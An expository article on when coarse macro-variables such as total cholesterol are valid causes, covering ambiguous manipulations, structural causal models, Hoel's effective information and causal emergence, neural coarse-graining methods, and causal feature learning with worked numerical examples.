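# Causal feature learning, causal abstraction and effective information as tests of valid macro-variables

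## When does a coarse description of a system count as causal?

Total cholesterol is the amount of cholesterol in a person's blood, added up over the particles that carry it. These include low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which promotes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which on the traditional view protects against it. Researchers once thought total cholesterol was an important factor in heart disease, and ran experiments that put patients on different diets to raise or lower it. Some experiments found that higher total cholesterol lowered the risk and others found that it increased the risk, as Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) recount in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. A diet can raise the total by raising either LDL or HDL, so two diets can raise it by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart. The effect of total cholesterol on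 heart disease therefore has no single value.

Total cholesterol is a macro-variable. The finer variables that determine its value, here the LDL and HDL levels, are micro-variables, and different combinations of them can give the same total. Temperature, gross domestic product and years of education are also macro-variables. Scientists often make causal claims about such variables, and many of those claims are presumably sound. The claim about total cholesterol was not, so a test that distinguishes sound claims from unsound ones would be useful.

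### Ambiguous manipulation

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), the philosophers Spirtes and Scheines illustrate the example with invented numbers. HDL and LDL can each be low or high, and total cholesterol is Medium whenever exactly one is high.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | Low | 0.4 |
| high | low | Medium | 0.1 |
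| low | high | Medium | 0.8 |
| high | high | High | 0.3 |

Suppose a doctor sets a patient's total cholesterol to Medium. The patient's risk of heart disease is 0.1 if the treatment makes HDL high and LDL low, but 0.8 if it makes HDL low and LDL high. In the imagined population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, which makes the overall rate of heart disease about 0.48. The same intervention can therefore leave a patient much better or much worse off than average. An intervention on a macro-variable is called an ambiguous manipulation when its effect depends on which micro-state it produces.

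Spirtes and Scheines accept both "either 0.1 or 0.8" and "can't tell" as answers when someone asks for the effect of setting the total to Medium. A statistician could also assign probabilities to the different ways of reaching Medium and take an average, but the result then depends heavily on those probabilities. A fifty-fifty mix gives 0.45, a little below the population rate, while the mix that occurs naturally in the population gives about 0.61, well above it. The choice of probabilities can therefore change even the direction of the effect.

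A randomized trial would produce the kind of answer they call misleading, a single number with no warning attached. Randomization deals with other differences between the patients, but not with the fact that the trial's drug reached Medium by one particular route, and no one could tell this from the trial's data.

Sums and averages can still be valid macro-variables. Spirtes and Scheines also give a version in which the risk of heart disease is 0.1 when total cholesterol is Low, 0.3 when it is Medium and 0.8 when it is High, whether HDL or LDL is responsible. In this version, setting the total to Medium has a determinate effect on heart disease. Eberhardt makes the same point in the lecture slides *Causal Macro Variables*, where total cholesterol is over-aggregated if HDL and LDL work against each other but a valid cause if they have the same effect.

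A macro-variable can be a sound cause of one effect but not of another. The example also contains another illness, which depends on HDL alone and occurs with probability 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low. Even in the well-behaved version, setting the total to Medium is still ambiguous for that illness.

### Models, interventions and confounding

All of this depends on the distinction between setting a variable and observing its value. The standard tool for keeping the two apart is the structural causal model, a set of equations, one per variable, that specify how each variable depends on others and on outside noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces the tradition behind these models to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes writes the equations with the programmer's assignment sign ":=", because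 each equation holds regardless of how the variables on its right-hand side got their values.

Rubenstein and colleagues give the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window. Each bulb is randomly on or off, and daylight is randomly present or absent. The room is light if at least one bulb is on or daylight comes in. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. It is written do(X = x), so do(B₁ = 0) means that the first bulb is off regardless of what its equation would have given. Nobody can reach the switch and there are no curtains, but somebody can unscrew the bulbs, so four interventions are allowed: removing neither bulb, the first, the second, or both. The allowed interventions are part of the model, and it has to give correct answers only for them. They need not be human actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's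 *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitably external causal process with no essential link to human agency.

Observing that two variables are associated does not show that one causes the other. Chalupka (2017) illustrates this with a barometer in *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation*. The needle's position is associated with rain because air pressure affects both, but moving the needle does not change the weather. A common cause such as air pressure is called a confounder, and the misleading association it creates is called confounding.

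HDL itself is a likely case. According to the review *Unmet Cardiovascular Risk Beyond LDL-C*, the Framingham Heart Study and several large studies after it found more heart disease in people with low HDL. Geneticists then studied people whose gene variants shift their cholesterol for life, which comes closer to an experiment. In a study of 73,513 Danes that *Beyond LDL-C* summarizes, each drop of 1 mmol/L in HDL cholesterol went with a 1.6-fold risk, but the causal estimate from the genes was 0.7-fold and inconclusive. The corresponding estimate for LDL was a 1.5-fold increase. *From Phenotype to Genotype and Beyond* reports that Voight and colleagues had already found in 2012 that genetically raised HDL did not reduce coronary heart disease. The genetic studies as a whole are mixed, but drugs that raise HDL have so far shown no protective effect, according to *A Comprehensive Review of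 the Genetics of Dyslipidemias*.

So "HDL protects" is best read as an assumption of the textbook example, which works without it. If HDL does nothing, raising total cholesterol is harmless through HDL but not through LDL, so the manipulation is just as ambiguous. Medical practice has moved to finer variables anyway. Patient Care Online (2026) reports that the American guideline of March 2026 sets targets for LDL and "non-HDL" cholesterol. Non-HDL cholesterol is total cholesterol minus HDL cholesterol, so it is still an aggregate, though a less objectionable one.

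### The same problem in other aggregates

*Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) lists well-known studies whose causes, like cholesterol, are aggregates. These studies estimate the effect of education on wages, of national income on democracy, and of calorie intake on body mass. The paper works with linear models. Suppose A = A₁ + A₂, where one unit of A₁ raises the outcome by 1 and one unit of A₂ raises it by 2. The effect of one more unit of A then depends on how its components change. The outcome rises by 1 if the extra unit comes from A₁, and by 2 if it comes from A₂. If A₁ rises by two units and A₂ falls by one, A still rises by one unit, but the outcome does not change.

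The aggregate A is linked to its parts by definition, so no experiment can set A and leave the parts alone. Tsao and colleagues conclude that any causal claim about an aggregate presupposes some distribution over the ways of bringing it about, even if nobody states it.

Tsao and colleagues object to filling the gap with the mix of parts found in nature, that is, to looking at the cases where A happened to have the value of interest. They argue that this mistakes a way of sampling for an experiment, which seems right. If the parts had no effect on the outcome and merely shared a common cause with it, the procedure would still show an "effect" of A.

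The ambiguity disappears if every part has the same effect relative to its weight in the sum. For education, this would mean that an extra year of kindergarten does as much for later wages as an extra year of high school, which is hard to believe. Allowing fewer interventions can also remove the ambiguity. Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, studies averages over zones on a map and proves, for linear models, that setting a zone's average has a definite effect exactly when the effects of the places inside the zone are equal along the permitted directions of change. If the only permitted change is to shift every place in the zone by the same amount, this condition always holds, and the effect is the weighted mean of the local effects. An average that is a sound causal variable for someone who can only make uniform changes may therefore be unsound for someone who can choose where inside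 the zone to act.

### Coarse-graining and transition matrices

Macro-variables can be compared by writing each one as a coarse-graining, a many-to-one function from micro-states to macro-states. This function partitions the micro-states into groups that do not overlap. Total cholesterol sorts the four combinations in the table into three groups. Temperature, in Chalupka's account, groups all arrangements of gas particles with the same mean kinetic energy. El Niño sorts the possible maps of sea surface temperature into two groups, according to whether a certain region of the Pacific is more than 0.5°C above normal.

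A system with only 8 states can be partitioned in 4,140 ways, as Jansma and Hoel (2025) note in *Engineering Emergence*, and most of these partitions are useless. A computer can be usefully described as logic gates, machine code or an operating system, but not as averages of random bits of different transistors. The choice of partition also affects correlations. Huang grouped the same 400 patches of a simulated map into 20 connected zones in different ways, and the correlation between two zone averages ranged from −0.95 to +1.00. At the level of single pixels, it was +0.35.

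A transition matrix contains all the information needed to analyze a system that moves from state to state in discrete steps. Each row corresponds to a current state and gives the probability of every possible next state. If these probabilities depend only on the current state, the system is a Markov chain. The row also gives the probabilities of what happens next when an outside intervention puts the system in that state. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) gives an example of a chain whose four states can be thought of as the on/off settings of two switches.

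| Current state | next: 00 | next: 01 | next: 10 | next: 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 01 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose we track only the first switch. The states then fall into two groups, {00, 01} and {10, 11}. If the first switch is off, it has a 2/3 chance of being off at the next step. If it is on, it is certain to stay on. These probabilities are the same for both states in a group, so "the first switch is on" has a definite effect.

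Another coarse description counts how many switches are on. It groups the states 01 and 10 together as "one switch on", just as the two Medium states were grouped for cholesterol. But 10 always leads to 11 in one step, and 01 never does. Setting "one switch on" therefore leads to "two switches on" with probability 0 or 1, depending on which switch we turn on.

### What hangs on the answer

A litre of gas contains about 10²² molecules, so it is more practical to describe the gas by its temperature than to model each molecule. That convenience alone does not make temperature a cause. Rubenstein and colleagues hold that a statement like "raising temperature increases pressure" is meaningful only if the coarse model is consistent with the detailed one about the effects of interventions.

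The human sciences have no equivalent of statistical physics to justify their choice of variables. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, note that human behavior can be modeled through neurons firing or through beliefs, desires and intentions, and ask what would make the second kind of model a faithful abstraction of the first. They ask the same about elections, which can be described voter by voter or in blocs such as midwestern blue-collar workers. In one example, 99 voters fall into three blocs whose members respond alike to two campaign advertisements. The bloc totals are enough to work out the advertisements' effects, but not if someone can also change a single person's vote, because it is unclear what intervention on a bloc would correspond to that. Spirtes raises a similar doubt, that extraversion may be a mixture of several traits and that the regions into which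 brain researchers group their measurements may combine parts that do different things.

Jansma and Hoel argue that if only the smallest parts of a system were real causes, most of science would describe things that do nothing. The view that every level of description is equally good is also hard to defend, because it would make averages over random transistors as good a description of a computer as any other. Chalupka takes a middle position, that macro-variables are specific to a task. For example, a grouping of Pacific wind patterns that captures their effect on sea temperature may not be the right one for their effect on average income in the United States.

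Three proposals try to make the distinction precise.

For Hoel, the best description of a system is the one with the most effective information, which is the amount of information that interventions on the system's state carry about its next state. A coarse description can score higher than the detailed one if grouping states removes enough noise and overlap from the transitions.

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt group two micro-states together when setting the system to either has the same consequences. The coarsest grouping that keeps all the information about those consequences is the fundamental causal partition. Total cholesterol fails this test because its Medium level includes both a state with a risk of 0.1 and a state with a risk of 0.8.

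Rubenstein and colleagues, and later Beckers and Halpern, start with a detailed model and a coarse one and check whether they agree. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention, intervening on the detailed model and then coarse-graining gives the same result as the matching intervention on the coarse model. A model with only total cholesterol fails this test because a single intervention on the total would have to match two interventions on the detailed model that have different results.

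## How does effective information choose a level of description?

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced effective information (EI) in 2001 to measure the influence of one part of a system on another. In 2013 Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi applied it to whole systems and compared detailed descriptions with coarse ones. They call it causal emergence when the coarse description has more EI than the detailed one.

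### From a transition matrix to a number of bits

Take a system with n states. An experimenter sets it to each state equally often and records what comes next. The average of all the rows of the transition matrix is then the distribution of next states over the whole experiment. EI is the average divergence of the individual rows from this average row:

EI = (1/n) × Σᵢ D(row i ‖ average row)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log₂(p/q), summed over the possible next states. It is zero when p and q are identical, and large when states that are likely under p are unlikely under q. Hoel notes that effective information equals the mutual information between the interventions and their effects. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

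In the chain with two switches, 00 and 01 each lead to 00, 01 or 10 with equal probability, while 10 and 11 always lead to 11. The average row is therefore (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2). Every outcome that can follow a given state is twice as likely after that state as it is on average, so each row diverges from the average by log₂ 2 = 1, and EI is 1 bit. With four states, EI can be at most 2 bits, and it reaches that maximum only if each state leads with certainty to a different successor. EI is zero if all the rows are the same, whether every state leads to a random successor or every state leads to the same one, because the experimenter's choice of state then has no effect on what follows.

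EI also splits into parts:

EI = log₂(n) × (determinism − degeneracy)

- Size, log₂(n), is the most information that a choice among n states could carry.
- Determinism is 1 if every state has a single certain successor and 0 if all successors are equally likely. It equals 1 minus the average entropy of the rows divided by log₂(n), where entropy is the uncertainty of a distribution in bits.
- Degeneracy is 1 if all states lead to the same successor and 0 if every next state is equally common overall. It equals 1 minus the entropy of the average row divided by log₂(n).

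Hoel defines effectiveness as determinism minus degeneracy. For the two switches, this is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, so their effective information is 1 bit, half of the 2 bits available.

At equal effectiveness, the size term gives a more detailed description higher EI. Hoel compares a light switch with a dial that has 256 settings and controls a bulb with 256 levels of brightness. Both work perfectly, so both have an effectiveness of 1, but the switch has 1 bit of EI and the dial has 8. A coarse description always has fewer states than the detailed one, so it has higher EI only if its effectiveness rises by a larger factor than its size falls. Reducing four states to two cuts the size from 2 bits to 1, so effectiveness has to more than double.

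### Intervening on a group of states

Computing EI for a coarse description requires defining what it means to set the system to a macro-state. Hoel defines this as an equally weighted average over the micro-states in that macro-state. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) gives the rule in two steps: choose a macro-state uniformly at random, then choose uniformly among its micro-states.

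Hoel's rule settles every ambiguous manipulation by convention. For Medium total cholesterol, it gives a fifty-fifty mix of high HDL and high LDL, although nothing about cholesterol singles out that mix.

The same happens if we describe the two switches by the number that are on. "One switch on" now leads to "two switches on" with probability 1/2, although neither 01 nor 10 leads to 11 with that probability. This description has an EI of 0.67 bits, while tracking only the first switch, which has a definite effect, gives 0.46 bits. The count scores higher because it has three states instead of two, which outweighs its slightly lower effectiveness. So EI can rank an ambiguous macro-variable above an unambiguous one. Neither has the highest EI in this chain, since the full four-state description has 1 bit, more than any coarse-graining.

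### When the coarse description wins

Hoel's simplest example of the opposite result has four states, here called A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, the system moves to each of those three states with probability 1/3. D always leads back to D. The table compares the full description with three of the possible groupings.

| Description | Size | Determinism | Degeneracy | EI in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
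| A, B, C, D | 2 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.81 |
| AB, C, D | 1.58 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| ABC, D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AB, CD | 1 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |

At the detailed level, the rows for A, B and C each diverge from the average row by log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits, and the row for D diverges by 2 bits, so EI, the average of the four, is 0.81 bits. Grouping A, B and C hides the randomness among them, so the group always leads to itself, as D does. EI rises to 1 bit even though the number of states has halved. A poor grouping, such as AB and CD, loses nearly all the information.

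The gap can be much larger. Suppose a system has 1,024 states. The last maps to itself, and each of the others is equally likely to move to any state except the last. The detailed description has an EI of about 0.01 bits, and the two-group description still has 1 bit.

A coarser description can have more effective information even when the system has no randomness. Hoel also describes a deterministic network of six AND gates, which switch on only if both of their inputs were on. An AND gate gives the same output for three of its four input combinations, so many of the network's 64 states lead to the same next state. Degeneracy is 0.59, and effective information is only 2.43 of a possible 6 bits. A search over coarser descriptions finds one with 3 bits, in which eight macro-states each lead to a different successor. Determinism is 1 in both descriptions, so the gain comes entirely from removing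 overlap between the effects of different states.

### Causal capacity

Hoel explains these results through Claude Shannon's theory of communication. A channel is a table that gives the probability of each output for each input, so it has the same form as a transition matrix. The amount of information that gets through depends on how often the sender uses each input. Shannon defined a channel's capacity as the most information that can get through under any distribution of inputs.

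The four-state example can be treated as a communication channel. A sender who gives each state its own meaning can transmit a twelve-bit message in six steps, but the receiver will probably get it wrong because A, B and C are indistinguishable at the other end. The coarse description, which uses only "ABC" and "D", works like an error-correcting code in that the message takes twelve steps but arrives without errors.

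The extra information comes entirely from setting D more often. A uniform experiment on the four states sets D a quarter of the time. A uniform experiment on the two groups sets D half of the time, and A, B and C a sixth of the time each. Applying the two-group frequencies to the original, ungrouped matrix again gives exactly 1 bit, so grouping the outcomes adds nothing. Hoel says that the choice of model "warps" the intervention distribution. Two EI values for the same system therefore describe different experiments on the same mechanism.

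Hoel defines a system's causal capacity as the highest effective information (EI) that any permitted model of it can reach. Causal capacity cannot exceed the channel capacity, because grouping outcomes never creates information and the permitted models correspond to only some of the possible intervention distributions.

This also explains why some systems cannot show causal emergence. A channel is weakly symmetric if every row contains the same probabilities in some order and all columns have the same sum. One example is a system in which every state leads with certainty to its own unique successor. By a known theorem, uniform inputs achieve the capacity of a weakly symmetric channel. The detailed description uses uniform inputs, so no coarser description can have higher effective information. The theorem does not apply to the four-state example because the row for D, with a single 1, is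 not a rearrangement of the row for A.

Besides grouping states, a modeller can change the intervention distribution by leaving some out. Hoel describes a chain of eight states, six of which lead to all eight states with equal probability while the other two map to themselves. The full model has an EI of 0.63 bits, while a model with only the two stable states has 1 bit. A modeller can also hold a component fixed as a background condition, or let it vary without representing it. In one system of eight elements, Hoel found that the highest EI came closer to the channel capacity as he allowed more of these choices.

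Knowing that two of a system's settings are reliable is useful to someone who wants to control it. But if dropping the states that lower EI counts as an improvement, a high EI alone cannot show that a model covers the whole system it describes.

### Learning the grouping from data

Hoel's small examples have a known transition matrix and few enough states to try each possible grouping. Real systems have neither a known matrix nor so few states. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* that finding the grouping with the highest EI becomes computationally hard for large systems.

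Zhang and Liu (2022), in *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence*, hand the search to neural networks. Their system takes a series of measurements, each consisting of p numbers, and looks for a description with only q numbers. It has three parts:

1. An encoder re-expresses the p numbers as p other numbers through an invertible network, then keeps q of them and discards the rest. The invertible step loses nothing, so all the loss happens in the discarding.
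2. A second network predicts the next macro-state from the current one.
3. A decoder fills the discarded places with random noise and runs the invertible network backwards, which produces a prediction of the next micro-state.

For each fixed q, the networks first learn to predict the next micro-state as accurately as possible. Zhang and Liu then compare the values of q and choose the one with the highest EI. Because the variables are continuous, they estimate EI from the learned prediction function and the size of its errors, and divide it by q so that descriptions with different numbers of variables are comparable.

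Methods that learn an encoder by maximising EI also require good predictions of the micro-state, because maximising EI alone has a degenerate solution. An encoder could assign the value 1 to every micro-state. The next macro-state would then also be 1, and a rule saying "the macro-state stays as it is" would never be wrong. In Hoel's discrete formula, a description with one state has a size of log₂ 1 = 0, so its EI is 0. The continuous version evaluates the learned rule over a wide range of inputs, including values that never occur, and the score grows without limit as the prediction error shrinks, so this useless description could score very well.

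Zhang and Liu rule this out by admitting only descriptions from which the decoder can predict the micro-state to within a chosen error. A constant macro-state fails because the decoder cannot reconstruct a varying system from it. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) treats this requirement as a correction to the original objective. The requirement also matters for discrete chains, since one of Hoel's eight-state examples scores highest when seven states with different effects are grouped together.

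The method recovers known answers in simple tests. In one, two sensors measure the position and velocity of an oscillating spring with equal and opposite errors, so adding the two readings cancels the noise. The estimated gain peaks at q = 2, the true number of variables. In another, the data come from an eight-state chain in which seven states scatter among themselves and the eighth maps to itself. Without being told the grouping, the encoder puts the seven states close together and the eighth apart.

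In this first version, EI is used only to choose between values of q and doesn't affect the grouping found for each one. In *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) use EI in training as well. They add a network that tries to recover the current macro-state from the next one, which is possible only if different macro-states have different effects. They also give rare macro-states more weight, so that the data resemble an experiment that sets each macro-state equally often. The reweighted data are still observations, so they can stand in for an experiment only if there are no unmeasured common causes. Yang and colleagues assume that there are no unobserved variables.

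Yang and colleagues tested this version, called NIS+, on 16 simulated birds flying in two flocks. Adding measurement error raised the gain from coarse-graining, as long as the predictions stayed accurate enough to trust. Adding randomness to the birds' turns lowered it. They conclude that coarse-graining can remove noise in the measurements but not noise in the dynamics. This conclusion is too general, because in Hoel's four-state example all the noise is in the dynamics and grouping removes it completely. Grouping works there because the noise never moves the system out of its group, whereas the birds' random turns broke up the flocks.

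### An application to brain scans

Yang and colleagues also applied NIS+ to data from functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The scans came from 830 people who had watched the same film clip. Each scan had about 140,000 dimensions, which the researchers reduced to 100 brain regions with a standard atlas. They trained the networks on data from 800 people and kept the other 30 for testing.

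The gain in EI was highest for a single macro-variable, q = 1, and the regions that contributed most to it belonged to the visual system. With 27 macro-variables the gain was negative, so this description had less EI per dimension than one that kept all 100 regions. In comparison scans of 50 people at rest, the gain peaked at seven macro-variables, the number of subsystems in the atlas.

The evidence that a single number can summarize the brain's response to a film is mixed. On the test data, the errors of the 27-variable model grew more slowly over several time steps than those of the one-variable model. Yang and colleagues suggest that the larger model had overfitted, meaning that it had learned accidents of its training data. Overfitting usually makes predictions on new data worse, so this explanation is not very convincing. The match with the seven subsystems is encouraging, although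 the 100 regions came from the same atlas as the subsystems. Nobody intervened on these brains, and the EI values describe interventions on the learned model.

### Causal Emergence 2.0

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) revised the theory to deal with two problems. The original version depended on one measure, EI, whose uniform interventions critics had attacked. It also singled out one best level, while a computer or a brain seems to work on several levels at once. The revised theory appeared in a journal as *Quantifying emergent complexity* (2026).

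To reduce the dependence on EI, Hoel starts from two simpler quantities. The sufficiency of a cause is the probability that the effect follows it. Its necessity is 1 minus the probability that the effect occurs when something else in the system happened instead. Comolatti and Hoel (2025), in *Consilience in Causation*, reviewed more than a dozen measures of causal strength from philosophy, statistics and psychology, and found that they all combine either sufficiency and necessity or the related quantities determinism and degeneracy. In a simple model system, every measure was higher at the coarse level under some conditions, and EI was the most conservative. This counters the suspicion that causal emergence is an artifact of one formula, but it is weaker support than a dozen independent confirmations would be, because the measures are built from the same quantities and several turned out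 to be identical.

The new score for a description is either determinism minus degeneracy or sufficiency plus necessity minus 1. Determinism minus degeneracy is the old effectiveness, which is no longer multiplied by size.

Hoel argues that the size term hid genuine cases of causal emergence. In his example, eight states form two blocks of four, and each state leads to any member of its own block with equal probability. The detailed description has a size of 3 and an effectiveness of 1/3, so its EI is 1 bit. When each block is treated as one macro-state, size and effectiveness are both 1, so EI is still 1 bit. The old theory cannot show emergence here because the transition matrix is symmetric, but the new score rises from 1/3 to 1.

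This gain does not depend on setting some states more often than others. Each block has half of the probability at both levels, and Hoel shows that the gain remains when he uses the frequencies with which the system visits its states on its own. Both descriptions carry exactly 1 bit about what happens next, but the coarse one scores higher because it uses its whole capacity of 1 bit, while the detailed one uses a third of its 3 bits. The revised measure therefore measures how efficiently a description captures causes and effects, and no longer how much it captures.

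To deal with the problem of the single best level, Hoel starts from the detailed description, merges more states at each step, and credits each level with any increase in the score over the previous level. The degree of causal emergence is the total increase along this path. In one chain of eight states, four of which have identical effects, the score rises from 0.66 to 1 as those four states merge, and further merging does not raise it.

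Emergent complexity measures how the increases are spread across levels. It is the entropy of the levels' shares of the total gain, so it is zero if one level is responsible for the whole gain and high if many levels contribute equally. In Hoel's comparison, a system made of two uniform blocks has an emergent complexity of 1.67 bits. A similar system, in which one state in each block behaves differently from the rest, has 2.56 bits because more of its gain comes from intermediate levels.

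To test whether a grouping misrepresents the underlying dynamics, Hoel starts a random walker in every state, follows it for five steps at both levels, and rejects the grouping if the distributions differ at all. In his view, such a check identifies valid descriptions but does not measure what they add. The score then has a narrower use than in the original theory, because it ranks descriptions that have already passed a separate test of validity.

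### From one path to all of them

The credit a grouping receives can depend on which path one takes through the system. Jansma and Hoel avoid this choice by considering all possible groupings together. They compare each grouping with every finer one that leads to it, and credit it only with the amount by which it exceeds the best of these. They call the groupings with positive credit the emergent hierarchy.

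Their introductory example has five states: a source, two states that form a cycle, and two sinks. Of its 52 possible descriptions, five receive any credit. The description that groups the states into source, cycle and sinks receives the most, and it is also how a person would describe the system. In a chain of six states, the score is 0.63 at the detailed level and 0.84 after grouping the states into suitable pairs. Another grouping with the same number of macro-states scores only 0.13.

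The number of groupings grows too fast to check them all in large systems. Jansma and Hoel use a procedure that repeatedly starts at the detailed level, makes promising merges, and averages over the resulting routes. They have applied it to networks of up to 40 states. Hoel's preprint explores another shortcut, which needs no search. It estimates the gain from the singular values of the transition matrix, which summarize how strongly the matrix acts in different directions.

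Jansma and Hoel also design systems in which the whole gain in score comes from a single coarse level. They use cycles in which each state has a probability of 0.8 of moving to the next state and 0.2 of staying where it is. For two separate four-state cycles, the detailed description scores 0.76, and the description that records only which cycle the system is in scores 1. No intermediate grouping improves the score, because a cycle has no natural parts. The original theory would favour the detailed description, since EI falls from 2.28 bits to 1 bit when each cycle becomes one state. A modeller who moves to the coarse level can no longer predict the system's position within the cycle, which the detailed model gets right four times out of five, and the revised score does not penalise that loss.

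Jansma and Hoel also drop the random-walker check. They say it made no significant difference to their results, but they do not show the data. Without the check, the emergent hierarchy can include a grouping whose transition probabilities misdescribe the underlying chain.

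## How does causal feature learning build macro-variables?

Causal feature learning accepts a grouping of states only if it correctly describes what interventions do, whereas effective information scores any grouping, including those that misdescribe interventions. Krzysztof Chalupka, Pietro Perona and Frederick Eberhardt developed the method for researchers who have detailed measurements but no list of macro-variables. For example, a neuroscientist may know that a neuron fires in response to some photographs without knowing which of their features matters. Their *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) begins with the pixels of an image and a single yes-or-no behavior. Chalupka's thesis extends the method to effects that also consist of many micro-variables.

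### Identical rows and identical columns

Let i stand for a fully detailed state of the cause and j for a fully detailed state of the effect. The method has one rule for each:

- Two causes i₁ and i₂ belong together if P(j | do(i₁)) = P(j | do(i₂)) for every effect j.
- Two effects j₁ and j₂ belong together if P(j₁ | do(i)) = P(j₂ | do(i)) for every cause i.

In a table with a row for each intervention and a column for each effect, the rule for causes merges identical rows and the rule for effects merges identical columns. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (Kinney and Watson, 2020) gives a small example with invented numbers, in which smoking habits affect age at death.

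| Intervention | 0–49 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 |
| Smoke another brand | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 |
| Do not smoke | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 |

All three rows differ, so the three causes stay separate. The outer two columns are identical, so death before 50 and death at 90 or later become a single effect.

The fundamental causal partition is the pair of groupings that these rules produce. It is lossless because the smaller table contains enough information to rebuild the full one. For example, the merged effect has a probability of 0.052 for Marlboro smokers, and its two members are equally likely under every intervention, so each has a probability of 0.026. Merging the two middle columns as well would lose information. Their combined probability for Marlboro smokers is 0.948, and an even split would give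 0.474 each instead of the correct 0.25 and 0.698. Chalupka proves that no coarser pair of groupings preserves enough information to rebuild the full table.

Manipulations cannot be ambiguous within this partition because all the causes in a group have the same effects, so Hoel's convention of averaging over the micro-states is unnecessary. In the cholesterol example, the rule for causes keeps all four combinations of HDL and LDL separate, but in the well-behaved version it merges the two Medium states, which gives total cholesterol.

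Kinney and Watson object to both results in the smoking example. The method separates Marlboro from other brands over differences of a few thousandths, although for most purposes they are the same cause. It also groups dying young with dying very old, which is hardly a meaningful category.

The odd category of effects does little harm to the causal description. In this table, smoking changes the probability of both outcomes by the same amount, so the category loses no information about the effects of smoking. The objection about causes is more serious because probabilities in real systems are almost never exactly equal, so a strict rule could put nearly every state in its own group. Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025), in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, likewise warn that the partition may be trivial if every micro-state has a different effect.

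Kinney and Watson propose grouping causes by their expected utility for a particular person. Causes that maximize it form one group, and all others form a second. For someone who mainly wants a long life, Marlboro and other cigarette brands all fall into the second group. This keeps the brands together, but because the method never produces more than two groups, it would also put a choice slightly worse than the best together with a fatal one.

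### Seeing an image and showing it

Both rules require the results of interventions, but most data come from observation. Chalupka and colleagues illustrate the difference with artificial black-and-white images whose contents depend on two hidden coin tosses. An image contains a vertical bar if the first coin lands heads and a horizontal bar if the second does. A neuron is more likely to fire if the image contains a horizontal bar, and also if the first coin landed heads. The first coin could represent a nearby tree that puts a vertical line in the image and affects the neuron in some other way.

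The table uses the probabilities from Eberhardt's slides, restated as the chance that the neuron fires.

| Bars in the image | Chance of firing when the image occurs naturally | Chance of firing when an experimenter shows it |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1/6 |
| vertical only | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| horizontal only | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| both | 1 | 5/6 |

Drawing a vertical bar does not make a tree appear. The first coin still lands heads half the time, whatever image the experimenter chooses. The chance of firing is therefore the average of 2/3 and 1, or 5/6, for any image with a horizontal bar. For any image without a horizontal bar, it is the average of 0 and 1/3, or 1/6.

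The observational partition groups images by how probable the behavior is when they occur naturally. In this example, it has four groups. The causal partition has only two, because under intervention the probability of the behavior depends only on whether the image contains a horizontal bar.

Chalupka and colleagues call the vertical bar a spurious correlate. The neuron fires two thirds of the time when a naturally occurring image contains a vertical bar and one third of the time when it does not, but adding a bar to an image does not change how often the neuron fires. In general, the spurious correlate is the variable that distinguishes the observational groups within a single causal group. Chalupka and colleagues prove that the causal variable and the spurious correlate together contain all the information in the image about the behavior, and that no variable with lower entropy contains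 all of it.

The causal partition identifies the distinctions that make a causal difference, but it still takes an experiment to measure how large the difference is, because the same distinction can also carry misleading information. Suppose there are only two images, one black and one white, and a hidden common cause affects both which image appears and the behavior. If the two images differ in their effects, the observational and causal partitions have the same two groups, and there is no spurious correlate to remove. The behavior can still be more likely after a naturally occurring white image than after an experimenter shows one.

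The observational partition comes from computational mechanics, a theory of patterns in physical and statistical processes that Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield set out in 2001. They group two histories of a process together if both give the same probabilities for every possible future. Chalupka notes that his definition of an observational group is equivalent to one in Shalizi's dissertation. Computational mechanics calls these groups "causal states", but it defines them by conditional probabilities, which can reflect confounding as well as causation. Barometer readings grouped by the weather that follows them would count as causal states, even though the barometer doesn't cause the weather. Chalupka and colleagues added interventions and hidden common causes, which let them distinguish observed relationships from causal ones. Hoel and colleagues avoid this distinction by treating all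 their data as the results of interventions.

### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

A square image of 100 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, too many to test individually. The Causal Coarsening Theorem states that the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational partition, except in a set of cases with measure zero. A case chosen at random has zero probability of being one of these exceptions. In all other cases, images in the same observational class also have the same effects, so observations can reduce the number of tests.

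In the example with the bars, a researcher can sort the images into four observational groups, show the neuron one image from each group many times, and merge the groups that give the same result. This requires testing only four interventions, one per observational group, however many images there are.

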